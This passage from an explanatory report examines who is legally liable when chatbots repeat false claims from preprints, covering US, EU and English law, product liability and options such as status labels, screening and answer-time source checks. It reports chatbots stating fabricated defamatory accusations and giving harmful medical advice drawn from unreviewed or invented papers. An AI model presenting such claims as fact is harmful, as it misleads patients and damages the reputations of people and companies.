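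The courts first considered section 6 in June 2024, in a case about articles on statins in the Mail on Sunday, a British newspaper. CMS's *Defamation update part two* explains that the judge extended the protection to fair and accurate summaries published elsewhere, because the public learns about science mostly from the general media. A chatbot's fair summary of a reviewed article might therefore qualify, but the same summary of a preprint would not. If a journal later published the Tarvexin paper after a genuine review, the protection would probably not cover the months when only the preprint existed.

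The patient would find it harder to sue the author. Courts have generally been unwilling to hold writers responsible for injuries to every stranger who reads their work, though deliberate fraud would strengthen the claim. The author may also have used a false name, live in another country or have no money, so both claimants would consider suing the server and the developer too.

### The server in the United States

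Section 230, part of a 1996 US law, is the main reason American websites can safely host other people's writing. It bars courts from treating a site as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider", in this case the author. The Coral Project's *Are sites ever legally responsible for what is posted in the comments?* explains that the protection covers negligence as well as defamation and applies whether or not the site knows about the content.

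The patient and the manufacturer would therefore have little chance of winning a lawsuit against an American preprint server. Even if the manufacturer sent proof that the data were invented, the server could leave the paper online without losing its legal protection.

Section 230 covers only other people's words. If the server's staff wrote a press release that repeated the accusation against the manufacturer, the server would be responsible for that text. It could still rely on the First Amendment, the source of the actual malice rule.

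In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, weakened this protection somewhat by ruling that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick argues in an article among Techdirt's *Section 230 stories* that the law was valuable mainly because it got bad cases thrown out as early as possible. A site may now have to pay for more of a lawsuit before it wins. The ruling does not bind courts in New York, where bioRxiv began and where Cornell ran arXiv until July 2026. But even a weak case that lasted a few months would cost arXiv far more than it spent on outside lawyers in the year to June 2023.

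### The server in the European Union

Under the Digital Services Act, as published by the Council of the European Union, a host is not liable for illegal content its users store if it does not know about the content, or if it acts quickly to remove it once it does. The Act only sets out when a host is protected from liability. If that protection does not apply, a claimant still needs a ground for suing under other EU or national law.

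False science is not generally illegal, so a reader's complaint that the Tarvexin paper is wrong would not end the server's protection. The manufacturer could complain that the paper defames it under national law by accusing it of hiding deaths. That complaint would give the server knowledge of illegal content only if a careful host could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A letter from the hospital named in the paper, confirming that the trial never took place, might make the illegality clear enough, but a dispute about statistics would not. The server has no general duty to look for illegal papers, and knowing that some of its papers are probably unlawful is not enough to make it liable for this one.

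Organisations with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets are exempt from some of the Act's other duties, including publishing yearly reports on their moderation and running a formal complaints system. arXiv, which had 27 employees in the spring of 2026, would probably be exempt. SSRN and Preprints.org belong to large publishers and probably would not be. Hosts of every size must accept notices of illegal content and give reasons when they take something down. arXiv often rejects papers without a detailed explanation, and it is unclear whether the duty to give reasons applies to a paper that never went online.

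It is also unclear whether the Act covers every non-profit server. In CESAER's *Statement by Research Organisations, Libraries, Repositories and University Networks* (2022), European research bodies asked lawmakers to exclude non-profit repositories because of the cost, and noted that an EU copyright directive already excludes them. Lawmakers did not add this exclusion to the Act. Science Europe's *A Digital Legislation that Works for Science?* nevertheless argued that such repositories fall outside the Act, but warned that the Act's vague definition of a service's users made this uncertain. Research Professional News' *Study finds EU academic organisations face legal uncertainty* reported that a later study for the European Commission also found "much legal uncertainty" for research organisations.

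Non-profit status alone probably does not put a server outside the Act, since the Commission has applied the Act's strictest rules to Wikipedia. A server that was not a host under the Act would have none of the Act's duties but could not rely on its protection, a disadvantage the research bodies did not mention in their statement.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the host's protection from liability in *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025. Someone had posted an advertisement on a Romanian classified-ads site, falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services. The court decided that the site could not use the protection against a claim under data-protection law, even though it had followed the rules on taking content down. Michael FitzGerald's *Judicial De-Simplification* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) describes readings under which the judgment applies to anything from a few kinds of online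 marketplace to all hosting services.

Data-protection law protects people, not companies, so Tarvexin's manufacturer could not use this ruling. An executive whom the author accused by name of hiding deaths might try to use it, but would need a court to accept the broad reading.

### The server in England and Wales

Under the Defamation Act 2013, the operator of a website has a defence if someone else posted the statement. The defence fails if the claimant cannot identify that person well enough to sue and the operator does not respond to a proper complaint as the regulations require. A server therefore faces more legal risk from a paper under an invented name than from one whose author it can identify. This gives servers a legal reason to check who authors are, which takes much less work than checking their results.

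Other parts of the Act favour a foreign server. A court will not hear a defamation case against a defendant based outside the United Kingdom unless England and Wales is clearly the most appropriate place for it. It also will not hear a case against someone who was not the author, editor or publisher of a statement if the claimant could reasonably sue one of those people instead. But a manufacturer that won its case against the author could ask the court to order the server to remove the paper.

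The Act covers only harm to reputation, so the patient would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim and persuade a court that the server owed a duty of care to someone who had never visited it. The claim seems unlikely to succeed.

### Whether stricter screening makes a server easier to sue

Server operators have some reason to worry that checking papers makes them responsible for what they post. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory message, partly because it moderated its message boards. Techdirt's *Another Casualty If Section 230 Gets Repealed* notes that Congress wrote Section 230 in response to a defamation ruling. According to the Cato Institute, a think tank, the law removed incentives for sites not to moderate.

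| Place | Effect of screening | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| United States | None, because Section 230 covers decisions to post, refuse or remove a paper | The server's own statements about a paper |
| European Union | Good-faith checks do not end the host's protection by themselves | Playing an "active role" that gives the server knowledge of the content or control over it |
| England and Wales | Moderation alone does not defeat the website operator's defence | A court might treat whoever decides to publish as an "editor" |

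*Platform Responsibility in the European Union* traces the European risk to cases involving Google and eBay, in which the Court of Justice asked whether the company had played a neutral or an active role. GALA's *CJEU Russmedia platforms responsible for personal data in advertisements* warns that reviewing content before it goes online may raise doubts about a host's neutrality. A server that checks for plagiarism and scope is probably still neutral. If its staff recalculated an author's statistics and asked for changes, they would be acting more like journal editors.

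In England and Wales, the *Defamation Act 1996* defines an editor as someone with editorial or equivalent responsibility for a statement's content or for the decision to publish it. A medRxiv screener fits this definition better than an arXiv moderator, because medRxiv staff approve each paper before it goes online, while arXiv posts a paper unless someone stops it. But lawmakers in both places took care not to punish moderation, so more thorough screening probably adds only a little legal risk.

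A server takes a greater legal risk if it finds a specific problem and posts the paper anyway. Suppose a screener noticed that some of the Tarvexin deaths had occurred before the trial began, wrote this down and let the paper through. In Europe the manufacturer could use the note as evidence that the server knew the accusation was false. Labelling papers "data verified" would also be risky, because the label would be the server's own statement and the patient might claim to have relied on it.

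### Terms and disclaimers

Authors who submit to arXiv accept terms that make them responsible for their papers. Terms like these can bind authors but do not bind the patient, who used only the chatbot and never agreed to them.

A notice that nobody has reviewed a paper also helps the server, because it becomes hard to argue that the server vouched for the results. If a chatbot leaves the notice out of an answer, the server can still point to it, but the omission may make the AI developer look careless. Many servers also have policies for removing papers on legal or ethical grounds. ASAPbio gives the example of personal data from the dating site OkCupid that someone had released under a scientific pretext.

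### Whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answer

An AI developer may not get the protection that the server has, because the developer's model writes the text that users read. Under Section 230, anyone who helps to create or develop content, even in part, is responsible for it. Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* quotes Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, as saying in 2023 that it "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates illegal content. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar during a Supreme Court hearing. A source told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI, a chatbot company facing a lawsuit, did not raise the defence.

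None of this binds a court. Senator Josh Hawley's 2023 bill would have settled the matter by excluding generative AI from Section 230, but it did not pass.

Federal judges in California have begun to decide when Section 230 protects sites that use AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, a site that used generative AI to moderate posts kept its protection in Ryan v. X Corp. (2024). In Bouck v. Meta, a case about fraudulent share advertisements on Facebook, the court rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in March 2026 because Meta's AI had allegedly helped to write the advertisements. It accepted the defence in a related case, Suddeth, because the claimants had focused on how Facebook's algorithms spread such advertisements. The law professor Eric Goldman compares the two cases in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) and adds that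 the court later dismissed Bouck on other grounds.

These cases suggest that a developer would be fairly safe from liability if its tool only listed the Tarvexin preprint in search results, but much less safe if the tool reworded the paper's claims in an answer.

But the developer has a better argument here than in most chatbot cases. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* predicts that AI companies will argue that their products merely "remix" other people's information, and that this argument will fail where the chatbot made up the false information. In the Tarvexin case, the author had already published the false information, so the developer could say that its model added nothing unlawful to it.

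The manufacturer would answer that the model chose the source and composed the sentences. American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* makes a similar argument about AI search engines, which combine several sources and decide what is relevant. The manufacturer would also point to any certainty the model added, for example if the author wrote that the drug "may" cause liver failure and the chatbot answered that it does. Dropping the notice about peer review has a similar effect. A short quotation with a link would be easier to defend than a confident paraphrase. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2024) likewise concludes that the legal analysis depends on a system's technical details.

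### Defamation suits against AI developers

Without Section 230, the developer would have to defend the answer itself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes what was apparently the first such suit. While summarising a real court case for a journalist, ChatGPT wrongly stated that Mark Walters, a gun-rights radio host, was accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia in 2023 and lost on 19 May 2025, partly because he could not show that the journalist had believed the answer. According to Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025), the judge also found that no reasonable person would have taken the answer as fact, given the record and the program's warnings, and that Walters, a public figure, could not prove actual malice.

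Goldman thinks the case was too weak to settle much. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), he points out that if general warnings about errors are always enough, lawsuits like this one have no future.

Tarvexin's manufacturer would have a stronger claim than Walters in one respect, because the patient believed the answer and acted on it. An answer that cites a real paper on a recognised server is also easier to believe, so a general warning might be a weaker defence.

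But fault would be harder to prove. Someone who repeats a defamatory statement is not usually excused because another person made it first, but a developer whose tool relied on an apparently serious source looks less careless than one whose model invented an accusation. The developer's position would weaken once the manufacturer had sent it evidence of the fraud. If the chatbot kept repeating the claim for months afterwards, the developer could no longer say it had no reason to doubt it.

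In a second case, which has gone further, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware over chatbot answers that allegedly included false accusations of sexual assault. Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the suit on 24 July 2026 (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). Starbuck says the chatbot's output included a statement that Google had deliberately biased the model against him. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses this as a new way to prove actual malice. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before the two sides had exchanged evidence.

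A chatbot's account of its own design is poor evidence, since models often make up explanations. The ruling helps the manufacturer more by showing that a case like this can survive the first attempt to dismiss it. The claimant may then get access to internal records that could show which sources the chatbot used and who at the company had received complaints.

### The patient's claim against the developer

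American courts have long protected publishers from claims like the patient's. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that product liability, which can make a manufacturer pay without proof of carelessness, applies to a book as a physical object but not to the ideas in it. The court also found that the publisher had no duty to investigate whether the book was accurate. The ruling would also help a preprint server if it lost the protection of Section 230.

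The judges distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, like a compass. They suggested that software that fails to work as designed might also be a product. The developer would compare its chatbot's answer to a page in the mushroom book, while the patient would compare the chatbot to a chart and argue that it was badly designed because it did not check the status of its sources.

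A federal judge in Florida made a similar distinction in May 2025, in a case against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. She let product liability claims go ahead over defects in the app, but not over the ideas expressed in it. The parties later settled, so no higher court will review her decision.

Two pending lawsuits against OpenAI could decide whether a court treats harmful advice from a chatbot as protected speech, a defective product or negligence, though neither is known to involve a preprint. A Florida pastor has sued in California, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In the other suit, over a mass shooting, a widow is contesting OpenAI's claim that the First Amendment protects it (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

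Timing would greatly affect the patient's claim. If the server had withdrawn the Tarvexin paper a month before the patient asked about the drug, the developer could have found the withdrawal notice with a simple check. If nobody had yet questioned the paper, the patient would have to argue that a medical answer should never rest on an unreviewed paper, or at least not without a warning.

### European product liability

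The patient may soon have a better chance in Europe. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that companies first put on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. Software counts as a product, and the directive's introduction, which the legal database Lexaris reproduces, classes providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The introduction does not count information as a product, however, so the rules do not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books.

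The developer would rely heavily on that exclusion. It would also cite a ruling under the older directive, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers with rheumatism to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader who left it on for about three hours had a severe skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, though the reader could still bring a claim based on fault under national law.

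The patient would reply that a newspaper only carries advice, while a chatbot finds sources, chooses between them and writes the answer. On this view, software that fails to detect a withdrawal is defective, whatever the withdrawn paper said. The argument is plausible for a withdrawn preprint but weaker for one that nobody had questioned, because the software may have worked as intended and the error was in the information. No court has interpreted the new directive on this point.

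If the exclusion did not defeat the claim, several rules would help the patient. A court could order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the log of pages, and would presume a defect if the developer failed to comply. It could also presume a defect if the patient showed that one was likely but technical complexity made it excessively difficult to prove. The developer could not exclude its liability in its terms of use, although clear warnings might affect how much safety users were entitled to expect. It also could not pay less because the preprint's author had committed fraud.

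The directive compensates people only for death, injury, and damage to property or data, so the manufacturer could not use it to recover lost sales. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Developers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Chatbots already on the market stay under the old rules, but developers update them constantly, so courts will have to decide when an updated chatbot counts as a new product.

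### Training summaries and the Federal Trade Commission

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, developers list the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text. A summary could show that a developer had copied arXiv, but the developer would not have to list individual papers or say whether it had removed the withdrawn ones. California has required a similar general summary since January 2026. Neither law would help the patient much, because the chatbot found the Tarvexin paper by searching the web.

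Copyright is a separate issue because it protects a paper whether or not its claims are true. Courts are still deciding when developers may train on other people's work, but those rulings will not determine who is liable for a false claim in that work.

Regulators can act even if nobody sues. In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

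The commission has given no public sign that it is looking at preprints. It would have an obvious basis for a case if a developer advertised its medical answers as based on peer-reviewed research while its tool drew on papers like the one about Tarvexin. The advertisement would be the developer's own statement, so Section 230 would not cover it.

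## Who should do the checking: servers, AI developers or others

Preprints.org took down the two bixonimania papers on 10 April 2026 and five days later published its view of the affair, *Preprints in the Age of AI*. In it, the editors say that telling preprints from reviewed articles is a task for AI developers, because the two can look alike to a program that has learned from patterns in text. They assign the server basic screening, mainly for breaches of publication ethics, and ask researchers not to submit fabricated work. They add that since 2024 the server has checked authors' details more closely for inconsistencies, introduced rules on disclosing AI use and involved its advisory board more in screening.

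This division has some logic, because a server can't control how a chatbot words its answers, but it also suits the server. One of the papers stated in its methods section that its authors had made everything up, and the editors do not explain why nobody at Preprints.org noticed.

arXiv puts the burden on authors. Everyone who signs a paper answers for all of it, including anything an AI tool wrote. This works on people with careers to protect, but bixonimania's lead author did not exist.

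Others put responsibility on users. Jonathan Goodman and Mariam Rashid, Cambridge social scientists quoted in Smithsonian magazine, write that "it's up to us" to avoid being manipulated by AI tools. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that people should be more careful when using commercial chatbots for health questions, but she also wants more humans to help check medical information. Caution helps, but a patient who has never heard of preprints sees only a fluent answer, perhaps with a link.

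Suber thinks deciding how AI tools should treat preprints is at least as hard as deciding how human researchers should. In the meantime, he thinks we should help the tools recognise more clues to falsehood, deliberate or not. A tool that ignored preprints in 2020 would have missed the first full results on dexamethasone, while one that trusted them would have recommended ivermectin.

### The duty-of-care argument

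Browman, Leopold and Anderson (2025) object to preprinting itself in *Preprinting does not meet science’s duty of care responsibility to society*. They accept that peer review is imperfect, but argue that servers create a significant risk to society by spreading unreviewed research, which can misinform people, damage trust in science and harm public health. In law, a duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid injuring others, and they apply the idea to science as a whole.

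Seth Leopold edits *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, one of the four journals that refused preprinted clinical studies in 2019. He and Howard Browman had already made their case at a meeting organised by ASAPbio. Leopold said that being right matters more than being quick in patient care, and that journals make authors tone down their conclusions. He also said that when a preprint and its corrected article are both in circulation, a later reader may find the preprint and miss the article. This point applies closely to AI search. Browman doubted that the four to six months a preprint typically saves make much difference to discovery in many fields.

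ASAPbio's staff replied that preprints let more critics see a manuscript while its authors can still fix it, and that the months saved add up as projects build on one another. They wanted clear labels and visible expert comments so that outsiders could read preprints with suitable scepticism. They blamed the problem of too many weak papers on "filter failure", the writer Clay Shirky's phrase, and hoped better search algorithms would help. AI tools now do much of the searching, and in 2025 they often failed to filter out even retracted papers.

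The dispute resumed in 2025 over *Preprints Serve the Anti-science Agenda* (Green, 2025), an essay by a wildlife ecologist who had founded a peer-reviewed journal. The essay compares preprints to blog posts that look like reviewed articles. Jo Havemann, who advises researchers on open science, rejected the comparison in the essay's comments. Havemann wanted servers to put reviewers' reports one click away instead of warning readers not to trust a paper.

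The duty-of-care argument is strongest in medicine, where a mistake can injure people who had no say in whether to post the paper. But a ban on preprints would not have kept bixonimania off Medium or out of the chatbots' answers of 13 April 2024. Leopold also raised a milder remedy, removing preprints that no journal has published after a reasonable time. With a one-year limit, the bixonimania papers would have been removed in spring 2025, months after a paper in Cureus cited one of them. It would also remove sound negative results that no journal would publish.

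### Which pandemic lessons apply to machines

Of the checks that preprint servers used during the pandemic, screening for possible harm applies best to AI systems. If a server refuses a paper, crawlers cannot copy it from there, although the author may post it elsewhere.

Preprint servers' warning banners don't reliably reach AI models. The hydroxychloroquine preprint on medRxiv came with a notice, quoted in The Scientist's *The Problem with Preprints*, that it "should not be used to guide clinical practice". A doctor who opened the page could hardly miss the notice. But a search tool may pass the model only a few paragraphs from the paper's results, without the notice, and converting papers into training text can remove such notices entirely.

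The quick withdrawal of the HIV paper protected anyone who opened the page afterwards. But if a crawler had collected the paper on the first day, a withdrawal after two days would have left the same words in the training text as one after eight months.

During the pandemic, the most dangerous preprints were usually the widely read ones. When AI tools draw on preprints, obscure false papers may be as dangerous, because they attract no public criticism. Criticism of a notorious paper may still reach a model through news stories.

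Telling a tool to rely only on reviewed work would not have been enough either. The International Journal of Antimicrobial Agents accepted the hydroxychloroquine paper one day after its authors submitted it. A tool that followed this rule would have treated the study as reliable from the day it appeared on medRxiv until the journal retracted it in December 2024.

### What others could do

| Option | Who would pay | Who already does something similar |
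|---|---|---|
| Stricter screening of health papers | Servers and their donors | medRxiv; VeriXiv, the Gates Foundation's server |
| Status labels that software can read | Servers, the agencies that register papers, and AI developers | Crossref |
| Leaving out preprints or giving them less weight | AI developers | No developer is known to do so because papers are unreviewed |
| Checks at the moment of answering | AI developers | Unclear; research tools often missed retractions in 2025 |
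| Review after posting | Mostly charities now; AI developers could pay | PREreview, Review Commons |
| Duties set from outside | Grant holders or AI developers | The Gates Foundation, for research it funds |

### Stricter screening of health papers

A server could hold every paper that makes a medical claim until someone had confirmed that its authors, institution and ethics approval were real. Venkitachalam (2024), who works for a company that sells language and publishing technology, proposes that software do most of this and pass doubtful cases to people. Journals could speed up their handling of papers that passed, which would give authors a reason to accept the delay. VeriXiv already runs a long list of checks before it posts a paper, though at launch it accepted only research funded by the Gates Foundation.

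Even a simple check of the author's university and ethics approval would probably have stopped both bixonimania papers. Asteria Horizon University was not in any list of universities and, being made up, had no ethics board to approve a trial on 50 people. The closer author checks that Preprints.org describes would be enough if staff applied them properly. But chatbots that were already repeating the blog posts about bixonimania would have continued to do so.

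Careful fraud is harder to stop because an author can name a real hospital and make up an approval number, which staff could check only by writing to the hospital. *Preprinting in AI Ethics*, in *Communications of the ACM*, predicts that AI-generated articles with fake data will pass most servers' checks, and that journals will catch them only somewhat more often. Jonny Coates notes in The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Open Access to Preprints* (2026) that even servers with screening are having trouble with AI-generated papers.

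Strict checks would also turn away honest researchers without an institution and delay true warnings about drugs. Servers would have to pay for the checks, which is why Venkitachalam suggests endowments, state support and shared tools. The estimate of $0.7 million for medRxiv's 2020 papers suggests that the cost need not be enormous for a medical server.

### Status labels that software can read

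Most preprint servers could make a paper's status available to software through Crossref, a non-profit that registers permanent identifiers for papers and keeps a public record of each one. A program can use the identifier to check whether the paper is a preprint or a journal article. In *Crossref and Preprints*, Preprints.org welcomed a record type for preprints because it would make them easier to tell apart from journal articles, especially in data mining.

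Crossref's *Preprint metadata recommendations* (2022) found that there was no recommended way to mark a preprint as withdrawn in its record. The advisory group that wrote it, with members from bioRxiv, SSRN, Research Square and Preprints.org, proposed one field for the withdrawal and another for the reason. Crossref agreed to add both but thought the reason could be optional. It was more cautious about notifying everyone who held a copy, partly because a server may have withdrawn a paper to protect confidential data.

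The link from a preprint to its later article also depends on somebody updating the record. Crossref's *What is posted content?* explains that Crossref emails the server when it finds a likely match, and the server must then declare the link. Crossref's *Discovering relationships between preprints and journal articles* counted 562,225 preprint records that listed a published version, but only 137,837 journal article records that listed a preprint. Crossref suspected that both sets were missing many links. Its method at the time required identical titles, so changing the title during review could break the link. An AI tool would then treat a reviewed paper as unreviewed.

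Journals have a fuller standard in *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), from the American standards body NISO. It recommends that a retraction be evident to software as well as to human readers, but it is voluntary and mentions preprints only as items related to a publication. Its list of interested parties ranges from publishers to long-term archives but omits AI developers. University repositories are further behind. *Ten recommended practices for managing preprints in generalist and institutional repositories* recommends that they link preprints to later versions and reviews, but acknowledges that many do not yet follow its advice.

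Labels would have helped only a little with bixonimania. From the spring of 2024, they could have identified the two papers as preprints to a tool. Preprints.org lists data fabrication among its grounds for withdrawal in *Withdrawing Your Preprint*, but it did not act for almost two years, so the labels could not have shown a withdrawal during that time. The blog posts had no such label. The Cureus article had one, and for 16 months that label would have identified a source for the invented disease as a journal article.

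Labels don't block anything by themselves, and they take little work per paper once a server has set them up. Their greater weakness is that a language model reads a paper's text, which doesn't include database fields. Crossref hoped that the new field would remove the need to change a withdrawn preprint's abstract, but a visible change may still be worth making for AI tools. Thelwall's models usually recognised a retraction when it was marked in the title. Servers could fill in the field and also put "WITHDRAWN" in the title.

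### Leaving preprints out

*Towards responsible research* (Dergaa, Chamari and colleagues, 2023) proposes leaving preprints out of the databases behind chatbots, banning citations of them, and letting only journal editors read them. Preprint servers would then hold papers for editors, who could invite authors to submit them to journals. Other researchers would lose the early access that preprints exist to provide.

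In a comment on Green's essay, Daniel Evanko made the milder proposal that research databases keep preprints but separate them by default, so that people have to choose to include them. The journals of the American Association for Cancer Research make a similar separation by requiring authors to mention preprints in the main text, as they would a private communication, and leave them out of the reference list. An AI developer could apply the same principle by having its system search reviewed articles first, and preprints only if it finds nothing else.

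Excluding preprints from training would not have changed the first answers about bixonimania, which came before the papers. Excluding preprints from search would have removed the two papers but left the blog posts, which had been through even less screening, and the Cureus article.

Excluding preprints would be a large loss in mathematics, physics and computer science, where researchers rely on arXiv every day. Reviewed articles would not necessarily fill the gap. Marjorie Hlava, another commenter on Green's essay, pointed out that crawlers can read open preprint servers but not the reviewed papers behind publishers' paywalls. Hlava saw this as a danger of preprints, but it also suggests that a tool without them would rely on other free sources, unless its developer paid for journals. Giving less weight to medical preprints in medical answers seems much easier to justify than excluding preprints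 altogether.

### A formal argument against filtering

Filtering can also make an AI summary of research less accurate. Kuhle (2026) shows how with a simple model in *AI-Augmented Research*. In it, many papers address a question with two possible answers. A share s of the papers repeat one AI system's answer. The others are careful, and each independently reaches the right answer with probability q, greater than one half. An AI tool then reports the majority view.

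An AI referee decides which papers to admit before the tool counts them. It accepts every paper that agrees with its own answer. If a paper disagrees, the referee accepts it with probability r, whether or not the paper is right.

If the AI's answer is right, the papers that repeat it only strengthen a correct majority. If the answer is wrong, the correct papers that get in make up (1 − s)qr of the original literature, while the wrong ones make up s + (1 − s)(1 − q). The summary is correct if the first quantity is larger:

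(1 − s)qr > s + (1 − s)(1 − q)

This simplifies to s < 1 − 1/(q(1 + r)). The careful papers outweigh the AI's mistakes as long as s stays below that limit. If s is above it, the summary repeats the AI and is right only as often as the AI is.

Suppose careful papers are right 80 percent of the time (q = 0.8). With no filter (r = 1), the summary stays correct as long as fewer than 37.5 percent of papers copy the AI's wrong answer. If the referee accepts only half of the papers that disagree with the AI (r = 0.5), that limit drops to about 17 percent. For example, suppose 20 out of 100 papers copy the wrong answer, and of the 80 careful ones, 64 are right and 16 are wrong. Without a filter, the 64 correct papers outnumber the 36 wrong ones. With the filter, only 32 of the correct papers get in, along with all 36 wrong ones, so the summary is wrong. If the referee accepts less than a quarter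 of the dissenting papers (r < 0.25), the summary repeats the AI's mistake even when no paper has copied it.

Kuhle proposes an unrefereed preprint server from which the AI tool would draw its summaries, with labels to show people which papers nobody has checked. Kuhle's reasoning is a good argument against letting AI systems judge whether science is sound by comparing it with their existing beliefs. It does not apply to checking whether a university exists or whether an author has withdrawn a paper, because those checks do not depend on whether the paper agrees with the AI. It counts against excluding preprints only to the extent that journals select papers that agree with existing beliefs, which they might do more often if they hand reviewing to AI.

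The model supports one kind of down-weighting. If 60 percent of papers copy the AI and q is 0.8, an unfiltered summary is wrong whenever the AI is wrong. The summary is correct if the tool recognises the copies and counts each as less than 0.4 of a paper, but recognising them is difficult because they contain the tool's own errors.

Kuhle also criticises arXiv for requiring peer review of computer science reviews and position papers, since this subjects them to the same filter as journal articles. This objection is weaker, because a review article mostly restates other people's results and so adds little independent evidence.

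Kuhle does not consider fabricated papers, but they are easy to add to the model. Suppose a share f of all papers is fabricated to support the wrong answer. When the AI is also wrong, these papers have the same effect as copies, so the limit applies to s + f. With q = 0.8 and no filter, a literature with 20 percent copies could withstand up to 17.5 percent fabricated papers.

When the AI is right, the filter helps by rejecting some fabrications. With q = 0.8 and no copies, an unfiltered summary stays correct with up to 37.5 percent of papers fabricated. With a filter that accepts half of the dissenting papers, the limit rises to 58 percent. Whether to filter therefore depends on whether AI mistakes or organised fraud are more common in the field.

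The model also depends on a large literature. The only two papers on bixonimania were fabricated, so a majority vote would have confirmed that the disease was real. Medical researchers also rarely judge evidence by counting papers. A single trial can sway a pooled result, as the Egyptian trial did for ivermectin.

### Checks at the moment of answering

A developer can have its AI tool check a source just before using it. The tool would look up the paper's identifier to see whether the paper was a preprint and whether its authors had withdrawn it, and switch to the published version if there was one. It would then search for support for the paper's claims from people unconnected with its authors, and tell the user what it found.

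This search for independent support would have mattered most in the bixonimania case. It is the only option that could have changed the answers of 13 April 2024, because it also applies to blog posts. A tool would have found some blog posts, and later two preprints with the same lead author, but no entry in any medical reference work. It could then have told users that the disease had only unreviewed sources and that no medical authority listed it. After November 2024, the tool would also have had to detect that the Cureus article took its information from one of the preprints and so added no independent support.

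A tool could also read the whole paper before relying on it. In this case the methods section would have settled the matter.

The developer would pay for the extra searches and computing, and users would wait a little longer. The main risk is that the tool would discount true findings because they were new. In January 2020, for example, few findings about the new coronavirus had much independent support. A failed check should therefore make the answer less confident but not suppress the finding.

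It is harder to say how confident the answer should be. Someone who replied to Suber complained that AI systems write as if their statements had been thoroughly vetted, although they have no way of scoring reliability. Dergaa and colleagues want an "accuracy index" next to everything an AI writes. The index would mislead people unless the developer had tested it against a large set of claims already known to be true or false, and few such sets exist for new research. Stating that nobody has reviewed the paper is less precise but easier to get right.

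A second AI model is also a poor substitute for an independent source. Kuhle cites a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

### Review after posting, at developers' expense

Public review can work very quickly when a claim is important enough to attract wide attention, but most preprints do not get that attention. *Preprinting in AI Ethics* describes a 2023 preprint that announced a room-temperature superconductor. Laboratories rushed to repeat the experiment, and within about two weeks other preprints appeared to have debunked it.

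Services such as PREreview, Review Commons and Peer Community In organise reviews of preprints. Coates warns that these services compete with the servers for donors and may start charging for each article. Money from AI developers would ease that competition. Such funding is plausible, because OpenAI and Anthropic have already helped to fund mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research.

Developers also know which preprints their tools use most often, information that no server has. They could send a list of these preprints to an independent body, which would choose the reviewers and publish the reports. At $50 to $100 an hour, four hours of review for each of 1,000 medical preprints would cost $200,000 to $400,000. Crossref's records can link a review to a preprint, so other AI tools could find the reports too.

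A reviewer would have recognised the bixonimania papers as a hoax within minutes, but chatbots probably used them too rarely to put them near the top of a list of most-used papers. Reviewers would also need to check a random sample of rarely used papers, and most would still go unchecked. This option doesn't block any papers, but a careless review could discredit a sound one, and reviewers often disagree. The independent body would also need protection from its funders, who might prefer lenient reviews of papers that praise their products.

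The amount of review that money can buy depends on how fast checking gets cheaper. In another part of Kuhle's model, readers with limited time trust papers by authors with good reputations, ignore those by authors with poor ones and check the papers in between. As writing gets easier and papers multiply, readers check a smaller share of them. In the extreme case, they trust or ignore each paper based only on its author's reputation. If a wrong result does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, they trust authors whose papers are right more than two-thirds of the time and ignore those whose papers are right less often.

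Kuhle cites an experiment that shows how unfair it can be to judge a paper by its author's name. When referees saw only the name of a Nobel laureate on a paper, 23 percent recommended rejecting it. When they saw only the name of a junior co-author on the same paper, 65 percent did. The trend toward relying on names reverses only if AI cuts the cost of checking proportionally faster than the cost of writing. This is a good reason for developers to fund checking tools as well as reviewers.

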